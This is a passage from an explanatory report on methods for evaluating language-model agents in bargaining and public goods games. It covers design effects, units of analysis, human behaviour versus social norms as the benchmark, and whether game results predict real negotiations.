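| Run | 100 | +6 | 1.2 | +3.6 to +8.4 |
| Wording | 10 | +6 | 4.0 | −3.0 to +15.0 |

If each wording counts as one observation, the average amount by which the agent's offers exceed its demands could be zero or slightly negative. Counting every run separately makes the agent seem to offer clearly more than it demands, but the extra 90 runs only repeat what the first run of each wording had already shown.

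The design effect measures how much information such repetition wastes. *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula as:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

n is the number of runs per wording, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same wording. In the example, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 10, so 100 runs give as much information as 10 independent observations. If ρ were 0.5, they would give as much as about 18. Adding wordings therefore usually improves the estimate more than adding runs of existing wordings.

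Each wording of a game can count as a separate unit if the claim is about one agent in that game, but ten wordings of the same game count as only one unit if the claim is about bargaining in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the stricter rule, counting a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, 195 rows of data contain only 75 units.

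For a claim about language models in general, the unit of analysis is the model, not the individual offer. Araujo and Uhlig collected thousands of offers, but from only six models, whose average margins were +7, +11, +17, +34, +16 and +32 points. The mean is 19.5 points and the standard error is 4.5, which gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 31 points. This interval assumes that the six resemble a random sample of models, which they don't. *GYROval* warns that common significance tests are unreliable with few units. With 11 to 20 models, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time may give them 8% to 12% of the time.

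When agents interact, the unit of analysis is the whole game, because each agent's choices depend on what the others did. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) measured how much interaction can change copies of one model. They gave eight copies of Qwen3-122B private documents about a budget decision. Some groups then talked for 30 rounds, while others didn't talk.

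On a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget, the answers of copies that had talked shifted about 0.9 points more than those of the silent groups, summed over five traits. For copies that wrote alone for the same number of turns, the difference was about 0.7 points, so much of the change may come from having a longer history. Either way, eight agents that share a conversation count as one observation, and so does a ten-round public goods game with four agents, even though it records 40 contributions.

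### Human behaviour or social norms as the standard

An agent's behavior can differ from people's without being wrong. Developers train most commercial models to give answers that people approve of, which may differ from what people do themselves. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested whether this training makes models better or worse at predicting human decisions.

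The researchers compared 120 pairs of open-weight models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned model from the same developer, trained further on instructions or human preferences. For each of 10,050 decisions in repeated games, they gave a model the rules and the history and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice. They judged the better model in a pair to be the one whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's actual choices. They excluded pairs in which neither model predicted well.

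| Human decisions | Base model predicts better | Aligned model predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of repeated game | 213 pairs | 22 pairs |
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, from the second round | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot games with two options per player | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Aligned models predicted people's choices better when there were no earlier rounds, but base models predicted them much better once there were. The researchers' explanation is that people bluff and retaliate as a game goes on, and alignment training lowers the probability a model gives to such choices. They also suggest that aligned models may do well in one-shot games because textbook games are common in training data, which again raises the problem of recall.

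Resembling people in a single round of bargaining is therefore weak evidence that a model will resemble them in a longer negotiation. People in the study's bargaining games only accepted or rejected offers, so the results apply to the responder's role and not to the size of offers. The models also predicted other people's choices instead of playing themselves, and a model may predict that people will retaliate but not retaliate when it plays.

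A test can instead use social norms as its standard. On Niszczota and Antoniou's appropriateness scale, which runs from −1 to 1, giving half the money scored about 0.78 for human players, while giving 40% scored only 0.18. Refusing an offer of 30% scored 0.17, refusing 40% was neutral at −0.02, and refusing half scored −0.36.

| Standard | Offer | Refusals in the standard ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
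| Maximum payoff | the least the counterpart is likely to accept | none |
| Average human behaviour | about 40% | offers below about a third |
| Social norms | half | acceptable up to 30%, neutral at 40% |

The six models that offered about half in SILICA don't match the average human offer, but they do meet the norm for what people consider appropriate. Human behaviour is the right standard for an agent that simulates people in research. For an agent that bargains on someone's behalf, the norm and that person's instructions are more relevant. An evaluator should choose the standard before seeing the results, because almost any offer up to half the total will satisfy one of the three standards.

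### Whether games predict conduct in real negotiations

No published study appears to have tested whether an agent's behaviour in a simple economic game predicts its behaviour in realistic negotiations. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) leaves open what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) tested only Claude Sonnet 5 and lists as unknown whether its results generalise to other models or beyond the games it used. According to *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), studies rarely examine how a model's behaviour changes between negotiation structures, for example when one side has more power.

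The indirect evidence is discouraging. The models in SILICA resembled people at the start of the public goods game but not at the end. In the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, a model's cooperation with copies of itself didn't show that it could adapt to other partners. When the researchers paired each of the five models with scripted partners that made every contribution a loss, none made the best response, which was to contribute nothing.

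A direct test would have a few dozen agents play both roles in the ultimatum game, then buy and sell in negotiations with messages, several issues and realistic outside options. If the agents with negative margins in the game also demanded terms as buyers that they refused as sellers, the game would be a useful early warning. Until someone runs such a test, results from the ultimatum game are evidence only about that game, and an evaluator who wants to know how a purchasing agent negotiates has to test it in purchasing negotiations.
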